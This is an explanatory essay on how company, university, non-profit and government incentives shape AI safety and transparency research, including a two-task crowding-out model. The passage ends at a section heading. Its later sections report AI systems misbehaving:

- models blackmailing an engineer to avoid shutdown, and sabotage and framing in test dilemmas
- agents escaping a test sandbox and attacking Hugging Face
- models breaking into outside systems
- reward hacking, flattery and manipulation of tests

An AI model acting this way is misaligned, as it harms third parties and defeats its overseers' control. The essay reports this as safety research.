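# Industry and academic research on AI: how institutional incentives shape which safety and transparency questions get asked

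## Where AI research is done and what each institution rewards

Universities and companies that sell AI products do most research on artificial intelligence (AI), and non-profit and government institutes do the rest. These institutions hire people who have similar training and read each other's papers, but pay and promote them for different things. Economists and sociologists of science have long studied how such rewards steer research. The subject has drawn attention in AI because a few companies now build nearly all of the most capable systems and employ many of the people best able to study them.

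A company team preparing to release a new version of a chatbot in a few weeks wants to know whether it beats the old version on standard tests and still refuses dangerous requests. A university group has no release date and needs a finding it can publish. For example, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Suzgun and Zou, June 2026) describes a Stanford study of how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions about emerging news. Accuracy differed substantially between regions, and the chatbots handled imperfectly worded questions poorly. The company could run the same audit, and perhaps does, but it can release its chatbot without one.

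### Some terms

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. Companies usually build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many developers let customers send requests to a model but keep its parameters private. Outsiders can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* to inspect and alter its internals, though some licences limit what they may do with it. Researchers compare models with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

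*Alignment research* is work on making a model behave as its developers or users intend. Much of it happens after the main training run, when developers adjust the model using feedback from people or other AI systems. *Interpretability* is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and how they produce its output. It generally requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders generally need to work with an open-weight model.

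*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between pre-deployment and post-deployment research. *Pre-deployment research* studies a model under laboratory conditions, before or apart from its use by the public. *Post-deployment research* studies how a released product behaves in use and how it affects people. The two can give different answers about the same model because a product includes more than the model. A company's own app may have filters and extra instructions that are absent when another business connects to the same model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. That business is then responsible for safety, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how well such businesses handle it. The best evidence would come from *usage data*, the records a company holds of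 how people use its product, such as conversations, ratings and error logs.

### Four kinds of institution

The usual arrangements are as follows, though individual institutions depart from them.

| | Who pays | Who picks the project | Who approves publication | What earns promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lab | The company, from sales and investors' money | Managers and senior researchers | The company | Better models and products; in some labs, papers too |
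| University lab | Government, foundation and company grants; the university | The professor in charge, within what grants cover | The authors, then outside reviewers | Papers, citations, grants |
| Non-profit institute | Foundations and other donors | Its staff, within what donors will fund | The institute | Work that donors, officials or the press use |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Its leaders, following government priorities | The institute, within security limits | Work that helps officials and improves safety |

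Companies control publication for commercial reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on contracts between companies and academic researchers, explains that a model trained on private data carries patterns from that data, so the company loses part of its lead if the weights leave the company or a paper contains enough detail for a rival to rebuild the model. Researchers, however, value being allowed to publish. In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite studies in which industry research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbade it.

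University researchers don't need a manager's approval to publish, but their promotion, grant eligibility and reputation depend on publishing. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a long drift towards judging research by paper counts, citation counts and journal rankings. That favours questions that turn into papers quickly. One researcher quoted in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) said that a doctoral student's peers may publish three papers a year, while a student who tries to get a system working for a partner organisation may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper.

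Non-profit institutes depend on donations. Strauss, Moure and O'Reilly, for instance, belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported their study. Such a group has no product to release, but it needs funders who care about its topic. Because the project focuses on disclosure, its researchers were likely to study what companies don't disclose.

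Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Its *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced models make them worse. In a recruitment advert, the institute promises freedom to pursue research "without product pressure" and opportunities to publish, but it acknowledges in the agenda that the work is too sensitive for it to publish all of its methods and aims. The institute also works on questions outside national security, and in June 2026 it announced RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks, in five languages and in text and speech.

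### The move towards companies

Important research has often happened outside universities. Chesterman and Loy mention Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes, almost always in partnership with academic institutions. AI is different partly because research at the frontier is so expensive. In 2021 the US federal government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on one subsidiary, DeepMind. According to Schneier and Sanders, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025.

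Researchers moved to companies that had more computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, an image-labelling contest, by a large margin with a neural network called AlexNet. The next year Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up from his lab to Google, and all three went to work there.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), provides the most thorough measurement of how many others made such a move. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys or tracked researchers through their publications, and tracking publications misses people who stop publishing, as those who join companies often do. Akcigit and colleagues instead matched researchers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database, to US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers and quarterly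 earnings. They classed people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or an adjacent topic than in any other field, which gave them a sample of 42,000 people over two decades.

The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry here means any main job outside colleges, universities and a small category of business and computer training schools. It therefore includes researchers at hospitals and non-profit institutes, as well as someone who wrote a few AI papers as a student and now writes software for a bank. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

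Pay in industry and academia diverged most among top earners. Annual earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while those for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million, and is probably wider in reality because the records exclude unexercised stock options and capital gains. The yearly rate at which AI researchers left academia for industry also rose, from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in the early 2020s. After 2017, the rise among researchers under 40 came entirely from moves to large, long-established firms.

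Akcigit and colleagues also estimated what happens to a researcher's output after a permanent move. Comparing people who left academia with people who stayed put would mislead, since those who change jobs differ from those who don't. They therefore compared academics who went to industry with academics of similar age, in the same field, who switched to another academic post, and tracked both groups from three years before the move to three years after it. By the third year:

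- The researchers in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group. The estimate is −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e<sup>−1.04</sup> is about 0.35, so roughly a third of the expected papers remained. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points.
- Their patents rose by 530%. Few academics patent anything, so this is growth from a low base, and the chance of gaining a patent in a given year rose by 6 points.
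- Their earnings were up 63% relative to similar job switchers within academia. Among scientists of all fields the same move brought 23%.

Before the move, the two groups showed no sign of diverging, which supports the view that the new job caused the fall in papers. But the people who chose industry may have already tired of writing papers. A more important limitation is that the study describes the labour market before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The job moves in this comparison took place between 2004 and 2018, the employment shares stop in 2019, and the earnings data stop in 2021.

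Some researchers work in academia and industry at the same time. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and these figures miss most consulting. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether formal joint posts have since become rarer. One said they have, and blamed companies that offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

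### Newer figures

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers later years. It uses a list of "notable" models from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Companies built 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025. Academia produced one alone and five jointly with industry, and the other two came from elsewhere. The list does not include every model, but a different selection would hardly close a gap of that size.

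Although companies build most of the models, academic institutions publish most of the papers. In 2024, academic institutions accounted for 68% of AI publications worldwide and industry for 11.5%, though industry's share within the United States was about 25%. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a similar split for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, with 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 in industry. Even so, Google and Microsoft each produced more of these papers than any university. Many of the papers from universities are about models they did not build.

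In the United States and Canada, 65% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Stanford HAI takes this as a challenge to the story of a "brain drain" from academia. Industry's share fell because universities hired more people from a larger graduating class, going from 79 new PhDs in 2022 to 145 in 2024. Companies hired about the same number in both years, 280 and then 288. These numbers are small, and they count only first jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers were the most likely to leave academia, so some of the 145 may not stay.

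### Why the employer matters for the choice of question

None of these figures shows what the researchers who left would have studied had they stayed. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do longer-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which commercial incentives may favour less, but they counted papers and patents and did not test this. Companies also publish safety research, some of it very widely cited.

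There are still good reasons to expect the employer to make a difference. Inside a company, a study of how a chatbot serves speakers of a minor language must compete for staff and computing time with projects that have an obvious business case. Chesterman and Loy accept that companies sometimes fund such work but argue that it will always struggle to compete. In a university, the same study competes with other projects that might yield a paper that year.

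Access also differs, often in the company's favour. Its researchers can work on the full frontier model and, if their employer agrees, on records of real conversations. An outsider studying how people change over months of talking to a chatbot has to recruit volunteers or use old or heavily summarised logs. Academic partnerships with companies can help, but according to Strauss and colleagues they typically limit access tightly and require corporate approval before publication. In 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace a model's behaviour back to its training.

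A company's priorities also affect researchers outside it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) argues that the technology industry's incentives can influence which questions a whole field thinks worth pursuing, and which answers bring grants, awards and tenure. When choosing a topic, a university professor may consider the interests of the company that funds the lab or hires its students.

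## The case that benchmark races and product deadlines crowd out questions

*Crowding out* happens when rising rewards for one kind of work draw effort away from another. People who think this happens in AI research generally accept that companies employ many researchers who care about safety. But they argue that a company racing to release the best model rewards some questions far more than others, and that the neglected questions include how a model reaches its answers and how it affects its users.

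Former company researchers have made the case most directly. Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that studied how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems able to do most economically valuable work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes Brundage's post about the decision to leave. Brundage wrote that AI companies do not by default give safety the attention it deserves, partly because their interests differ from society's. Brundage added that companies struggle to make believable promises about safety and others struggle to check them, which encourages everyone to cut corners. The examples ranged from preventing biased or invented answers to guarding against catastrophes.

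Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit his governance research job at OpenAI in April 2024, thinks that incentives also affect what staff believe. He told Goldman, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that it was unsurprising companies conclude humanity would benefit if they won the race to AGI, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized." OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo had chosen to leave, and colleagues content with the company's priorities had less reason to talk to reporters.

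Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, computer scientists who have worked at both Google and Harvard, focus on neglected questions. Their *Dashboards for AI* (2025) argues that chatbots need instruments, as cars do, to show users what the system assumes about them and about itself. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reports a talk in which Viégas recalled the first steam locomotives. Their builders made them increasingly powerful "because they were useful", without gauges for measures such as water consumption, and some exploded. In the magazine's paraphrase, political incentives as well as technical barriers could hinder dashboards for AI. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that, at a 2025 workshop where the two showed a prototype, participants proposed policy incentives for companies to open their models. But neither researcher blames benchmark races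 in these pieces, and Viégas was co-leading a Google team on people and AI when she gave the talk.

### A worker with two tasks

Economists have a standard model of crowding out, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Many employers pay a fixed wage even though theory suggests they should pay for results. The model can explain this even where employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying more for the measured parts draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

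A stripped-down version applies to an AI researcher who divides effort between raising a model's benchmark scores, t₁, and studying its transparency, t₂. The employer rewards each unit of benchmark effort with w₁ and each unit of transparency effort with w₂. Rewards here include promotion and computing time as well as pay. The effort costs the researcher

½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁t₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of a task harder than the one before. The last term links the two tasks. If k is positive, time spent on one makes the other harder.

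The researcher picks the amounts that make total reward minus total cost as large as possible. At that point, the last bit of effort on each task costs exactly what it earns:

w₁ = t₁ + k·t₂  
w₂ = t₂ + k·t₁

Solving for transparency effort gives

t₂ = (w₂ − k·w₁)/(1 − k²)

The benchmark reward appears with a minus sign, so raising it reduces transparency work even if the employer values transparency as much as before.

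With k = 0.5 and both rewards at 1, the researcher puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the benchmark reward rises to 1.8, transparency effort drops to 0.13. At a benchmark reward of 2, it drops to zero. The researcher is then doing 2 units of benchmark work, so starting any transparency work would add a burden of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit, equal to its reward. Total effort has risen from 1.33 to 2, so a manager would see the researcher working harder.

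| Benchmark reward (w₁), with w₂ = 1 | Benchmark effort, k = 0.5 | Transparency effort, k = 0.5 | Transparency effort, k = 0 | Transparency effort, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.27 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 1 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

The last two columns show that a higher benchmark reward crowds out transparency work only if the two tasks compete for the same effort. If they are independent (k = 0), the reward has no effect on transparency work. If they are complements (k below zero), so that progress on one makes the other easier, a higher reward increases transparency work. That could happen if a tool for inspecting a model's internals also helped engineers find out why it fails at coding. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's chatbots came from researchers whose main concern was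 future AGI.

The simple version also takes the rewards as given. In the full model, an employer chooses them, knowing that its measures are noisy and that workers dislike risk. The simple version covers only one researcher with one job, so it leaves out the possibility that a company that wins customers by topping a benchmark can hire more people, some of whom may study transparency. It also omits curiosity, although one could count a researcher's interest in a subject as part of w₂.

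Proponents of the crowding-out view describe four ways companies end up near the bottom of the k = 0.5 column. High scores raise the reward for benchmark work. Deadlines make it harder to find time for both tasks. The legal and reputational harm from bad news lowers the reward for looking for it. Reorganisations give one team both jobs.

### Measurable scores win attention

A benchmark score is a single number that a company can put in a launch announcement and customers can compare with a rival's. Few findings about transparency can be reported that way. A manager choosing between two projects can see what three more points on a coding test would be worth, but would have to guess at the value of knowing what a chatbot assumes about its users.

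*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025), documents how much effort companies put into one leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same request and asking which they prefer. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

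Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them would be real.

Companies whose models appeared more often in the Arena also received more data on what its users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data greatly improved a model's results on Arena-style questions. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer was welcome to submit more models for testing.

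The study is good evidence that companies will work hard for a ranking that customers and journalists watch. It is weaker evidence of crowding out, because Singh and colleagues did not examine what Meta's engineers would otherwise have done. The engineers might have tuned chatbots for some other purpose.

### Release dates leave less time for open-ended study

Deadlines favour questions that a team can answer in time. Rachael Tatman, a linguist who used to work at the data-science company Kaggle, told the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases that an academic can spend years on a single paper. In her experience of industry, a long-term project would last about three months.

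Some questions about transparency take a long time to answer. Viégas and Wattenberg think it will take extensive experiments to learn which of a chatbot's internal states people benefit from seeing, and that designers will need much real-world experience before they can write best practices.

In the model, a tight deadline means a higher k, because an hour spent on one task is badly needed for the other. Transparency work stops when the benchmark reward reaches 2 if k = 0.5, but at 1.25 if k = 0.8.

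The best-known reports of rushed work concern safety testing at OpenAI. Meyer's sources said that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. If automated tests now do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks, counting days overstates the change. But automated tests cover only questions that somebody has already thought to ask, and people need time for open-ended study to find others.

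Anthropic has described a similar problem in its own testing. Its first safety policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round three days late in 2024, and that the extra days improved the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This deadline came from a safety rule, so deadlines can harm slow research even when no product launch is involved.

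A safety study with no deadline can still finish too late to cover the newest models. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. It called the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end (Anthropic, 2026).

Release and training schedules have since proved more flexible than the reports from 2024 and 2025 might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently paused training. Both companies also said they would work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on outside reviews of safety incidents. Some people in the industry credited an open letter, signed by senior figures at both companies, that asked for a mechanism to slow frontier development if needed. A commentator widely believed to work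 at OpenAI welcomed the pauses but wished the companies had acted before anything went wrong.

### Findings of harm create legal and reputational risk

A company benefits modestly from a study that finds its product harmless, but a study that finds harm may lead to bad publicity or an expensive redesign. If someone sues, the internal report may also become evidence that the company knew about the harm. In the model, these risks reduce w₂, the reward for transparency work. If w₂ falls from 1 to 0.5 while the benchmark reward stays at 1, the researcher does no transparency work.

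Saurabh Bagchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, makes the argument for security research in Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*. Bagchi writes that companies forbid their researchers, often explicitly, from "poking holes" in products that bring in money, while academics make their names by finding such holes. Bagchi cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 in order to speak freely about the dangers of AI. An older example is Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, after which Quartz raised concerns about the company's power to veto unflattering papers. (Google has said that Gebru resigned.)

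Bagchi works at a university, and "forbidden" is too strong as a general description. Anthropic, for example, runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways round its safeguards. Companies also have reasons to look for flaws, since one they miss now may cost them more later.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. Engineers can often fix a flaw in a filter within days, and the company can then take credit for the fix. But if a study found that people who talk to a chatbot every evening become lonelier, the obvious remedy might be for them to use it less, and the company would have paid for research that could hurt its sales. A manager can avoid such a result by funding a different project, without having to suppress anything.

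### Research teams lose their separate place

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products." Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. In October OpenAI also disbanded Brundage's team and moved its members to other teams.

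The two-task model gives a reason to worry about this. A researcher who works only on transparency chooses t₂ = w₂, so with w₂ = 1 they put in one unit of effort, whatever the company pays for benchmark scores. If a reorganisation gives the same person a share of the benchmark work, and the benchmark reward is 1.8, their transparency effort falls to 0.13. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, which is partly about job design, implies that employers should keep hard-to-measure work separate from work with strong measured rewards.

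However, it is unclear whether OpenAI moved these researchers into product work. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed after the superalignment team closed had joined teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI put its chief economist in charge of the economists on Brundage's team, and Brundage did not say where the others went. Other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of its existing models, and the company set up a new safety committee the month it dissolved the superalignment team.

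Putting researchers and engineers together also has advantages. Bagchi prefers universities for security research, but thinks real impact comes from building a fix into the software, which almost always requires people in industry. A separate team may be free to choose its questions but still have trouble getting its findings used.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy change

Anthropic's leaders have long said they want to compete without giving up safety, so the company is a useful test of how strong competitive pressure is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an interview that balancing the two is a struggle, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The same month, the company rewrote the main promise in its safety policy.

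Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger safeguards for models with certain abilities, such as giving significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised that, regardless of what other companies did, it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, Anthropic would pause training until the security was adequate.

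Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

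Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. That is right about the unconditional pledge, but the new policy keeps two conditional ones for highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

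The crowding-out argument is about the situation between these, in which rivals are close and at least one is careless. The policy requires no delay in that situation.

Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, and it described the political climate as hostile to regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Painter as saying the company thought it needed to go into "triage mode".

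The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and its explanation for this requirement may be the clearest support any company has given for the crowding-out view. Anthropic hopes that public goals will force progress on work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource, because it requires several teams to cooperate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and may run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." In the model's terms, k is positive and the company is trying to raise w₂. However, Anthropic was writing about safeguards as well as research, and it did not list any studies that had been crowded out.

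Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the main division between company plans and industry recommendations. In November the company announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, on AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

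Anthropic held back products nine months after giving up its promise to stop in some circumstances, which counts against any argument that commercial pressure always wins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a company can counteract it by setting an example that others feel obliged to match. Anthropic can still reverse the pause, however, and it will become more expensive to maintain if a rival gains customers in the meantime.

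### Benchmarks can measure safety too

If companies chase benchmark scores, researchers can score safety too. They can count how often an AI model helps with a dangerous request or invents a source, and a company that doesn't want to rank last will work on the problem. In the model, a good safety benchmark raises w₂ by making safety work visible to the people who hand out rewards.

A measurable safety question can evidently compete for a company's attention. For example, one goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that matched the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. This gave the team a target and a way to judge success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared its results with those of bounties run between April and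 September 2026, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

Safety scores have the same weaknesses as other scores. A developer that tests 27 versions and publishes the safest result will look safer than it is. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Anthropic says it can't offer guarantees partly because AI systems are getting better at detecting and manipulating tests.

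Some questions cannot be scored because they have no agreed right answer. Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a coding assistant that accurately estimates how skilled its user is. Some users would find the estimate reassuring and others would find it insulting, so a designer has to decide whether to display it, and making it more accurate would not settle that decision. They raise a similar problem about a chatbot's guess at a user's gender, which may be relevant when the user asks for advice on clothes but may still be something the interface should not show.

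Other questions take too long to answer. Researchers can measure whether using a model for a year makes someone better informed or more dependent, but a team can't run that study on a model its employer plans to replace in three months.

Overall risk is hard to judge for a different reason. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic used to rely on fixed levels with lists of required controls. Partly because the tests are inconclusive, it now asks for a reasoned argument that a model is safe, and competent people can disagree about such an argument.

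Finally, people can only write benchmarks for problems they have noticed. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Its pre-release tests had not been set up to measure flattery, but writing a test for it was fairly easy once people had complained.

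## The case that companies are best placed to study safety

Defenders of company research argue that only a model's developer can do much of the safety work on it. Only OpenAI, for example, could withdraw the flattering ChatGPT update, find out what had gone wrong in its training and train a replacement. Defenders also argue that the most serious risks appear first in the most capable models, which only their developers can train, alter and inspect fully, while universities have to make do with older or smaller ones. In their view, developers also have a reason to look for problems, because unsafe or unreliable products lose customers and invite lawsuits and regulation.

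### New models bring new problems

A limited internal trial at OpenAI supports the claim that some risks appear first in the most advanced models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and added closer monitoring before it let some staff use the model again. Outsiders could not have found these failures, because they did not have access to the model.

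In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating. Anyone who wanted to test safeguards on a model that capable had to work at OpenAI or get its permission.

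Other risks don't require a frontier model. Flattery, invented facts and social bias all occur in open-weight models that run on a single graphics chip. A chatbot's effects on people's habits probably depend as much on how many people use it, and for how long, as on how capable it is.

### Studies from inside the companies

Anthropic's work on blackmail is an example of research that needed a developer's access. In earlier tests, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads in a company's email that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this and how to stop it without merely teaching Claude to pass the test.

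The researchers considered whether some part of Claude 4's training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests Claude acted by itself using software tools. Without safety training for that situation, Claude seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet and books, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The researchers had to know what was in Claude's training data to reach this diagnosis.

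They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
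| Claude also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, although they did not resemble the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the tests. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

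None of the Claude models in this study was open, and the researchers used unfinished versions that Anthropic does not release, along with some of its private training data. Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. A university group could try the same comparison on an open-weight model. That would be worth doing because Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's training setup, and because Anthropic designed the tests, trained the models and graded the results. But a university group could not have diagnosed Claude 4 or changed how Anthropic trained its successors.

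Some company research needs much less access. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five on one problem at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics chip, checked the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

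The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score its work) of the gap to a perfect score. For every problem, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per problem, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

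A university could have run this part of the study. The models being trained were small open-weight models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. The benchmarks were public, and Chen and colleagues have released their code. Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting the graphics chips.

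The last experiment did need Anthropic's access. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten problems. The full training may do a lot that the audit did not measure.

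OpenAI had even more unusual access after one of its own accidents. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been working on and added security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, according to OpenAI. To run the same test, an outsider would have needed an unreleased model, permission to turn off the safeguards and detailed records of the attack.

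Companies can give outsiders such access to their models when they want to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and it was the institute that reported the model's unauthorised actions on the internet. So if only developers can fully study their models, that is largely because they don't permit others to. This is at least as good a reason to open the models to more outside researchers as it is to leave the research to companies.

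A company can miss what is in its own records. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR's outside review.

### OpenAI's training pauses

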